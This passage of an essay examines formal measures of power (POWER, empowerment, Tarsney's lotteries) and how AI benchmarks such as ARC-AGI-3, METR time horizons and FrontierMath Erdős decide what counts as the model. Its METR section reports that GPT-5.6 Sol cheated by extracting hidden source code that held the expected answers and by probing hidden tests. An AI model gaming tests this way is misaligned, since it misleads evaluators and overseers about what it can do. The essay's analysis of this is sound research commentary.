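The next step is to average over goals. If the rooms' rewards are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a single room is worth 1/2 on average and the best of three is worth 3/4. The corridor therefore has a POWER of 1/2 and the hall a POWER of 3/4. A hall with *n* doors has a POWER of *n*/(*n* + 1).

The arithmetic is the same as for the perfect chooser with 4 or 256 options among 1,024 outcomes, except that here the goals are random and the options fixed, instead of the other way round. Four doors give a POWER of 0.8, and 256 doors give about 0.996. The extra doors add little because POWER measures average reward. Optimisation power is a logarithm, so it keeps growing as the target shrinks.

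The figures also depend on which goals the average includes. If the only goal is to be in the corridor's room, the corridor has a POWER of 1 and the hall has none. Turner and colleagues point out that even the state of being shut down has the highest possible POWER if that is all the agent wants.

Turner and colleagues respond by swapping the rewards among the states in every possible way. If one of the four rooms contains a prize, the corridor is the better position when the prize is in its room, and the hall is better in the other three cases. They prove more generally that if one position offers a copy of everything a second offers, perhaps under different labels, then at least as many swaps favour the first as favour the second. But this counts every swap equally, and they acknowledge that some goals may be more likely than others.

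### The lottery ticket

POWER assumes an agent who chooses perfectly, so the POWER of a position does not depend on who occupies it. It therefore measures what the position is worth to an ideal agent, which may be very different from what it is worth to a less capable one. Turner and colleagues give the example of a lottery, where there is a policy under which you choose the winning ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win.

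The example of the village idiot and the abandoned bank account raises the same difficulty. He can type any 12 characters at a keyboard, including the account's password, and a perfect chooser in his place would type it. Telling him the password therefore doesn't change his POWER, even though it would make him rich.

In an appendix, Turner and colleagues replace the perfect chooser with the best plan that a particular agent knows for each goal. They imagine an agent with an astronomical number of possible actions that can go into a left-hand or a right-hand room. On the left, half the actions lead to one end and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a first end, one to a second, and all the rest to a third. An agent that learns by trying things out will almost certainly never find the two rare actions. With rewards between 0 and 1 as before, the two rooms have these values:

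| Agent | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Knows everything except the two rare actions | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Perfect chooser | 2/3 | 3/4 |

The right-hand room gives more power than the left-hand one to a perfect chooser, but less to an agent that doesn't know about the rare actions. Which room gives more power therefore depends on the agent using it. The revised measure also rises as the agent learns, so it no longer separates position from skill.

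### Empowerment

An older measure does without goals. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, wanted to avoid designing a new utility function for every robot and every task. They treated an agent's actions as messages, the world as a communication channel, and the agent's later observations as what comes out at the other end. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

empowerment(s) = the maximum, over all ways of choosing actions, of I(actions; later observations)

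Here I is mutual information, the number of bits by which the observation reduces uncertainty about which action came before it. If an agent has eight buttons that each light a different lamp, its empowerment is 3 bits. If all eight light the same lamp, its empowerment is 0. If it has two buttons and each lights the other's lamp 11 per cent of the time, its empowerment is about half a bit. The corridor with one door gives 0 bits and the hall with three gives about 1.6.

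An agent can have high empowerment without being good at anything. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment – an Introduction*, note that the pattern of actions that reaches the maximum isn't the agent's own behaviour. Two agents with the same body, senses and surroundings therefore have the same empowerment, however much they differ in intelligence. But the maximum again depends on an ideal user, who makes full use of every available action, including those a real user would never find.

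Empowerment also depends on the agent's senses, because an agent's influence on the world counts only if the agent can observe it (*Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, 2021). A general who orders an attack and never learns what happened gains no empowerment from the order, though most people would say he exercised power.

*Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes the control an agent could have in principle (objective empowerment) from the control it believes it has (subjective empowerment). Before the village idiot hears the password, he thinks every string is equally unlikely to work, so his subjective empowerment over the account is 0 bits. Afterwards he can decide whether the account opens, so it rises to 1 bit. But a gambler who is sure that he controls the dice by blowing on them also has high subjective empowerment, so the measure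 counts false beliefs as well as knowledge.

Another choice is how many steps ahead to look. Turner and colleagues describe a small world in which empowerment never settles, because it depends on whether that number is odd or even.

The most serious difficulty is that empowerment counts all distinguishable effects alike, whether or not anybody could care about them. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, imagine a robot that decides which of two sets of controls a person can use for three steps. One set is a board of seven switches. At each step the person can flip one switch or do nothing, so there are eight choices per step and 9 bits over three steps. But no switch affects any of the four goals the person might have.

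The other set of controls lets the person achieve any of the four goals with certainty. The three steps can go in 13 distinguishable ways, because the person can reach one of four goals at one of three times or do nothing. The person's empowerment is therefore only 3.7 bits, so a robot that maximises it would offer the useless board.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare empowerment with a measure by Heitzig and Potham that starts from the probability that a person would achieve each goal if they pursued it:

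individual power = log₂ Σ (probability of achieving the goal)^ζ

The sum runs over the possible goals. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which favours reliable over uncertain success. The useful controls score log₂ 4 = 2 bits, while the useless board scores minus infinity because every probability is zero.

The probabilities describe how the person would actually behave, which may be far from perfect. If ζ is 2 and the person fumbles the useful controls half the time, the score falls from 2 bits to 0. This score is probably closer to what people mean by somebody's power, but it measures the person's skill and position together.

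Empowerment and individual power often rank positions differently, even without a contrived example like the board of switches. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, in which every outcome was a possible goal. The rank correlation between the two measures averaged 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement. Real environments contain many effects that nobody cares about, so agreement there could easily be lower.

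### The mirror image of a measure of intelligence

POWER is roughly Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence with the roles reversed. Legg and Hutter score one policy across many environments, whereas Turner and colleagues score one position across many goals, assuming the agent acts optimally from every position. Someone has to choose how to weight the environments in the first measure and the goals in the second.

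The two scores don't determine what a particular agent will achieve in a particular position. A brilliant surgeon might score highly as an agent, and the command of a fleet might score highly as a position, but the surgeon may be a hopeless admiral. Her success depends on whether her skills suit the position, which neither average measures.

People can also use a measure of power to measure intelligence. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) proposes measuring empowerment per joule of energy. As with the billion-dollar gift, a machine's score rises if an engineer adds working buttons that use no extra energy, even though its program stays the same.

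### Three notions of power

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "power". *Robustness and Resource Control* (Levinstein and Rushing, 2023) distinguishes three notions of power that writers on AI risk tend to conflate.

*Resource control* is the ability to allocate or withhold things that are valuable to humanity, including other people's work. The US president, the Federal Reserve and Goldman Sachs all have a great deal of it. An observer can judge how much the president has without knowing what he wants or how intelligent he is. But the observer has to decide which resources matter. Levinstein and Rushing leave out control of one of Jupiter's moons, because humanity's fate doesn't depend on it.

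*Goal robustness* means being well placed to achieve a particular goal even if things go wrong. If two people are taking a bus to the airport and only one has money for a taxi, that person has more power in this sense, because she can still get there if the bus breaks down. This kind of power depends on the goal, since money does little to help someone become a Catholic monk. It also depends on the person's abilities. A car is much more useful for getting to work on time if you can drive, and a chess position that wins for one player may lose for another.

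*Goal-agnostic power* means being well placed to achieve many different goals. It is relevant when an observer doesn't know what an agent wants. The probabilities involved are the observer's. POWER is a formal version of it.

The presidency shows how much these notions can differ. It gives enormous control over resources, but it would hinder someone who wanted to play professional baseball or avoid the press. Levinstein and Rushing remark that most people would happily take $10 million, while many would actively avoid becoming president.

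Resource control comes closest to a definition of power that assumes no intelligence, but it only describes who controls what. To know what someone could achieve with those resources, we also need to know their goals and abilities, or assume they would use the resources perfectly.

### How many options does a position have?

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that POWER is a poor guide to the kind of power people worry about. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he points out that an agent has more POWER when it is better placed to achieve its goals, whatever they are. An agent that wanted to be shut down could therefore seek POWER by shutting itself down, which would give it no control over anyone.

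Thorstad also shows how much depends on the way a modeller divides the world into states. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. The theorem about swapping rewards then implies that most goals would favour going to Dreamland.

The same trick works on the corridor. If its single room becomes nine rooms that differ only in which sheep the agent counts, the corridor's POWER rises from 1/2 to 9/10, above the hall's 3/4. Its empowerment rises from 0 bits to 3.2 if the agent can tell the rooms apart. The nine rooms should surely have nearly the same reward, since hardly anybody cares which sheep they count, but this assumes something about what agents value, which averaging over all goals was meant to avoid.

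The philosopher Christian Tarsney tries to define power without assigning weights to goals. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), he describes a position by the set of lotteries it makes available, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. In the simplest version, one position gives at least as much power as another if it offers every lottery that the other does. Standing in a hall with three unlocked doors therefore gives more power than standing in the same hall with one door locked.

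This version can't compare the hall with the corridor, because they lead to different rooms. Tarsney therefore also considers a version that lets an observer swap the labels on the outcomes, and this ranks the hall higher. But it still leaves many pairs unranked. For example, it doesn't rank these two kinds of influence over four equally likely outcomes: ruling out one outcome, which leaves a 1/3 chance of each of the others, and raising the chance of one outcome to 1/2, which leaves the others at 1/6 each.

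| What the agent wants | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid one disaster (worth 0; the rest are worth 1) | 1 | 5/6 |
| To get one prize (worth 1; the rest are worth 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Average over random goals, as in POWER | 0.6 | 0.6 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers to rule out the disaster, while one that is hard to please prefers to raise its chance of the prize. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict which of two positions an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. POWER ranks every pair of positions, but only because it assumes a distribution of goals. In this example it gives a tie, and a slightly different distribution would break the tie.

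Under Tarsney's definition, intelligence is one source of power among others. He counts new information as a gain in power because an agent that knows more can follow plans that depend on what it has learned. He counts improvements to the agent's own thinking for the same reason. The village idiot therefore gains power when he hears the password, which fits common sense better than the result under POWER.

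This broader definition also makes some claims about power trivial. Tarsney quotes the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who warns that if "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without giving anything up, then power is useful by definition. By the same reasoning, if clear thinking counts as part of power, then "intelligence leads to power" is not a discovery.

POWER partly avoids this problem. Turner and colleagues describe a choice between two positions, one with a POWER of 3/4 and the other with 2/3. For random goals, moving to the position with lower POWER is optimal twice as often, because going to the other usually involves a detour.

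In Tarsney's sense, several people can also have power over the same outcome at once. He imagines friends ordering a pizza, each so meek that they would accept any topping someone else suggested. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the pizza. People can't share control of resources this way, because a person who controls all the world's iron leaves none for anyone else.

### Do money and authority have a value of their own?

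The usefulness of money seems to depend less on its owner's abilities than the usefulness of a car does. Someone who can't drive can pay for a taxi, or sell their car to someone who can drive. Trade lets people use other people's skills, so a market price may seem to measure what a resource is worth regardless of who uses it.

However, the price of a car depends on many other people being able to drive. If nobody could, the car would be worth little more than its metal. The price therefore reflects other people's skill but not the owner's. The owner's skill matters again as soon as she spends her money. Two heirs who inherit equal fortunes will soon be able to achieve very different things if one hires an honest manager and the other hires a crook.

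Authority depends on other people even more directly, because an order achieves nothing unless someone carries it out. Two ministers may start with the same legal powers, but the one who gives sensible orders may keep her officials' trust for years, while the one who gives absurd orders may be ignored after a month. How much they can achieve with those powers therefore depends partly on their judgement.

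Some comparisons hold whatever the user's skill. Anyone can do at least as much with £2 million as with £1 million, provided they can leave the second million unspent. But whether £1 million gives more power than a seat in the cabinet depends on who the recipient is and what they want. The same was true of the talking AI's telephone line and the man's weapons.

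## What do tests of people and AI systems decide in advance?

The reader who raised the power objection in 2008 suspected that anyone applying Yudkowsky's definition would really rely on another idea of intelligence, one that already excluded money and nuclear warheads.

Nobody tests people or AI systems by computing bits of optimisation power, so we can't check this suspicion directly. But anyone who designs a test of ability has to make the same choice about what the test-taker may bring along, what counts as success, and how much time or money an attempt may use. If the suspicion is right, these decisions will depend on what the designers already think intelligence is.

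### Pencils, glasses and processors

Another commenter in 2008 pointed out that IQ tests already try to leave resources out. Examiners usually fix the time and forbid mechanical aids, so the only resources people can use are those that can't be taken from them, such as their genes and education.

In the arithmetic section of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, one of the most widely used IQ tests, people solve spoken problems within a time limit and without pencil or paper. The vocabulary section has no time limit. In another section, people copy patterns with coloured blocks and earn extra points for speed. The test's designers evidently decided that speed is part of intelligence in some tasks but not in others.

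Examiners also let people wear glasses, which can raise a short-sighted person's score a great deal, just as a calculator could raise the score of someone who is bad at sums. They allow glasses and forbid calculators because they think arithmetic has something to do with intelligence and eyesight doesn't. That is sensible, but it doesn't follow from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, since both aids help people achieve them.

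Designers' expectations sometimes affect which questions a test includes. When Lewis Terman and Maud Merrill revised the Stanford–Binet test in 1937, they dropped some trial questions on which boys and girls scored very differently, because they judged those questions unfair. The finished test therefore couldn't provide independent evidence that boys and girls are equally intelligent.

IQ tests also assume that the test-taker is human. *A Computer Program Capable of Passing I.Q. Tests* (2003), by Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe, describes a fairly small program that scored close to the human average on several published tests. In people, skill at continuing a series of numbers tends to go with many other abilities, so a few dozen questions can tell us a lot about what a person can do, but they can't tell us as much about a program written to answer such questions.

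The 2008 commenter imagined a test for computers that might forbid an internet connection but not penalise a fast processor. Computer Go contests of the time worked much like this. Entrants supplied their own hardware and got little extra credit for winning on a weak computer such as an Apple II. Hardware can matter a lot in Go. David Silver and colleagues reported in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (2016) that the version of their program AlphaGo that ran on many machines won 77 per cent of its games against the version that ran on one.

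The organisers of the 2009 World Computer Chess Championship limited every entrant to eight processor cores. In 2010 they lifted the limit and added a second championship, in which all the programs ran on identical machines. The open championship finds the best combination of program and machine, while the second compares programs running on the same resources.

The second championship treats processing speed as a resource that should be equal for everyone, while the Wechsler test treats it as part of intelligence and gives a higher IQ to people who work through simple symbols quickly. The difference has a practical reason, since organisers can give two programs the same processor but can't give two people the same brain. Even so, the tests count the same property as intelligence in a person and as equipment in a program.

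### What may a model remember?

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small, unfamiliar computer games that grew out of Chollet's work on measuring intelligence. The player sees a grid of coloured cells, gets no instructions, and must work out the rules and the goal by playing. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines intelligence as efficiency and mentions data, time, computing and risk as resources that a player might save, but makes what it calls an "opinionated decision" to count only actions, meaning moves that affect the game.

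The score for a level is the square of the ratio of a good human tester's number of moves to the AI's. If the person needs 10 moves and the AI needs 20, the AI gets 25 per cent. If the AI needs 100, it gets 1 per cent. The score doesn't count thinking, so an AI that reasons for an hour before each move can score as high as one that moves at once. The rule usefully penalises blind trial and error and allows a direct comparison with people. But it is slightly at odds with ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, which describes true intelligence as solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources". The leaderboard shows the cost of a run next to the score but doesn't include it in the score.

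The designers also considered a game only if at least two of ten human testers could finish it, which is why they can say that humans solve 100 per cent of the games. OpenAI estimated from the records of play that the average tester would score only 48 per cent on the public games.

The most disputed choice concerns the harness, the software around an AI model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions during a test. In April 2026 the foundation planned to use no harness for its official results. It wanted to measure the model's general intelligence, and success with a harness built for these games might be due to the people who built it. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent without a harness and 97.1 per cent with a specially built one. In another game it scored 0 per cent with or without the harness, so the benefit did not carry over.

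OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objected that even the plain setup included choices that affected the score. OpenAI's models reason privately before they reply, and the official software deleted this reasoning after every move. It also discarded the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games under these conditions, and 38.3 per cent when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long records instead of cutting them. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but the objection is fair, because people who take the test can remember why they made each move.

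By September ARC Prize was publishing two results. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for a newer OpenAI model under a Standard harness, which lets any model carry forward the notes it chooses to write, and under a Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long records in the way OpenAI intended:

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
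|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |

Changing the harness raises Astra's best score from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent. Varying the amount of reasoning changes the Provider Adapter score by only about three points, though this sounds much more like a feature of a mind than the harness does.

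Whether the higher score belongs to Astra depends on where we draw the agent boundary. Under the Standard harness, Astra is a little like Henry Molaison playing an unfamiliar game with a notepad. If the preserved reasoning is Astra's own memory, that harness hides one of Astra's abilities. But if preserving the reasoning is a service that OpenAI provides alongside the model, the Provider Adapter gives Astra an ability it doesn't have on its own.

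According to ARC Prize, the Standard result shows how models compare under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter result shows how well a model does with the features its provider designed for it. ARC Prize believes that a future AI with human-level general intelligence should succeed under the Standard conditions, but it used the Provider Adapter when it found that Astra needed fewer moves than the median human on 96 per cent of levels.

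Neither harness matches the conditions of the human tests. The human testers had no scratch pad, whereas Astra can write notes under both harnesses. The testers also couldn't run code, so ARC Prize credits both the model and its tools for the results from a third harness, in which Astra wrote its own maze-solving software.

Test designers also have to decide whether to allow written reasoning. The Wechsler test, for example, forbids pencil and paper for arithmetic. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* concludes that if Astra had to answer without first writing out its reasoning, it would succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person roughly 15 to 40 minutes. Astra's developers and users hardly ever impose this restriction, so the figure is a poor guide to what Astra can do in practice. It is a better guide to how much Astra can work out without leaving a written record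 that people could check.

### Cheating and the creative shortcut

METR, which tests how well AI models can work on their own, expresses results as a time horizon, as explained in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For most of its tasks, which mainly involve software, METR pays skilled people to do the task and records how long they take. It then gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is one half. A model with a horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, however fast the model itself works.

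METR (2026) had trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR's definition of cheating covers exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. In another, it put code into its trial submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. Sol's time horizon depends on what METR does with such attempts:

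| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as robust, and it warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Still, the highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, although Sol's behaviour was the same for both. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* noted that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, Sol would be far ahead of Opus.

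METR stated its rule and published all three figures. It also concluded, from the long-term trend in AI and other test results that OpenAI had supplied, that Sol was probably not much more capable than other leading models at software and research tasks. METR was therefore using a separate estimate of Sol's ability to decide how far to trust its own measurement. That is close to what the 2008 reader suspected, though it is also good practice to doubt a measurement that other evidence makes implausible.

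Extracting the hidden answer is the kind of creative shortcut that Yudkowsky wanted a definition of intelligence to respect. Under his definition, the trick deserves full credit if Sol preferred the highest score, but it was a failure if Sol preferred to write the program METR had asked for. METR usually judges success by its own goal instead, because nobody knows for certain what Sol prefers, or whether it prefers anything.

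In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky acknowledged that an operational test would conflict with his wish to respect shortcuts, so he gave up the test. METR chose to keep the test, which meant giving up on respecting shortcuts.

METR's choice suits someone who wants to know whether Sol could do ten hours of an expert's work, because ordinary work rarely has a hidden answer to copy. But counting an attempt as a failure, instead of leaving it out, treats the task as one Sol couldn't do. A teacher who gives no marks to a pupil caught copying doesn't find out whether the pupil could have answered the question. If Sol could have done some of the tasks honestly, 11.3 hours is too low.

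The rule is much less suitable for someone who worries about losing control of an AI. That person especially needs to know whether the AI can find hidden files and exploit bugs, and a score that counts these actions as failures can make a dangerous system look weak. METR deals with this by reporting the cheating separately, as an undesirable tendency.

ARC-AGI-3 treats shortcuts more favourably, but it caps the reward for them. Suppose a person needs 20 moves for a level and an AI finds a trick that finishes it in 2. The AI is ten times as efficient as the person, but it gets full marks and a small bonus, as if it were only 15 per cent more efficient. *ARC-AGI-3* justifies the cap as a way to stop one odd level from distorting the average. Someone who thinks that discovering such tricks is the best evidence of intelligence would want to remove the cap.

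### Two, five or seventeen problems

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test based on 68 of the hundreds of unsolved problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about the problems, chose these 68 as especially significant and difficult. An AI has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. It gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and the four other models tested solved none.

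Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and various changes to the setup. Astra solved 5 problems across all the attempts, which cost more than $220,000 in total, compared with about $20,000 for the original run. Epoch AI says that this total of 5 is not a score and that Astra's score is still 3 per cent.

Even the original score of 2 depended on OpenAI's prices. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices when they ran the test, so they used Sol's. Astra's real prices were about twice as high, so it had worked with nearly twice the intended budget. In that run it had also solved a third problem, a question from 1931 that Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. Adamczewski and Bloom removed that solution from the score because it had cost $405 at Astra's real prices. If OpenAI had made Astra 26 per cent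 cheaper, the same work would have cost just under $300, and Astra would have scored 3 out of 68.

Requiring proofs in Lean affects the scores too. When an OpenAI model settled another famous Erdős problem, the written proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on. A model could find a brilliant argument but run out of money before it finished translating it into Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that their scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability. But a computer can check Lean proofs, so a panel of experts doesn't need to agree that they are correct.

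Epoch AI's other test of unsolved problems has different rules. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), models can search the web and have four attempts at each problem, and their budget is set in tokens (units of text) instead of money.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from a collection of over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. The page lists solutions from the official run separately from those found in Epoch AI's other attempts and those found by everybody else. This separation is useful because, as Bloom and Adamczewski point out, companies announce their successes without saying how often they failed or how much they spent, so outsiders know the number of solutions but not the success rate.

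The figures 2, 5 and 17 are all correct. Astra's result was 2 with a small, fixed budget and 5 when Epoch AI was willing to keep paying, while 17 is what anyone managed by any means. Someone who asks how good Astra is at mathematics has to choose between 2 and 5, which differ partly because of how much money was spent.

### Does it help to state the choices?

Evaluators have a good answer to the charge that they rely on an idea of intelligence without admitting it, because they disclose their choices. ARC Prize labels its harnesses, METR published three time horizons, and Epoch AI explained twice in one announcement why 5 was not a score. Anyone who disagrees with those choices can use the other figures.

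People can make misleading comparisons when scores are quoted away from the evaluator's page. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how people compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own report had made the same comparison. With the Standard harness for both, Astra scored 62.7 per cent and Sol 7.8 per cent, which is still a very large gap.

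Testers don't always follow their written rules either. ARC Prize's testing policy limits each run to $10,000, yet all the Astra runs in the table cost more than that. People can also miss the effect of a choice that is public. OpenAI was puzzled by Sol's low scores until its staff examined how the official software handled the model's memory.

A broader defence is that all measurement needs conventions. Athletics officials don't recognise a 100-metre record if the tailwind was stronger than two metres per second, but that doesn't make running speed a matter of opinion. Conventions also leave much of the result open. Epoch AI chose the budget and the problems, but the number solved still depended on the model. Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

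This defence is right but incomplete, because wind is easier to correct for. Physicists can estimate how much a given wind helps a sprinter and adjust the time, but nobody has a similar correction for preserved reasoning. As with the telephone line and the weapons, how much the equipment helps depends on who uses it. Sol gained 25 points from OpenAI's two settings on the public games, and Astra's best score rose by 37 points on a different set of games. A model that writes excellent notes might gain almost nothing.

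The best reply is that people can choose between test setups by considering the purpose of the test, without a theory of intelligence. A company planning to use Astra should look at the Provider Adapter score, because its staff can use those features too. A researcher comparing models from several companies has reason to prefer the Standard harness. A government worried about misuse should ask what a model can do with the largest budget and best tools that anyone is likely to give it, so for that purpose the result of 5 problems is more informative than the result of 2.

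The reply fails when the purpose is to find out how intelligent something is. ARC Prize wants to know how far AI still is from human-level general intelligence, and OpenAI could accept every number in the table but disagree about which column measures that distance. To settle this, they would have to agree on whether a mind includes the reasoning it has preserved from earlier moves. Money and warheads were easy to exclude because hardly anyone thinks of them as parts of a mind. People don't agree about preserved reasoning, written notes or another $105 of computing, and calculating how improbable the outcome was doesn't resolve that disagreement.
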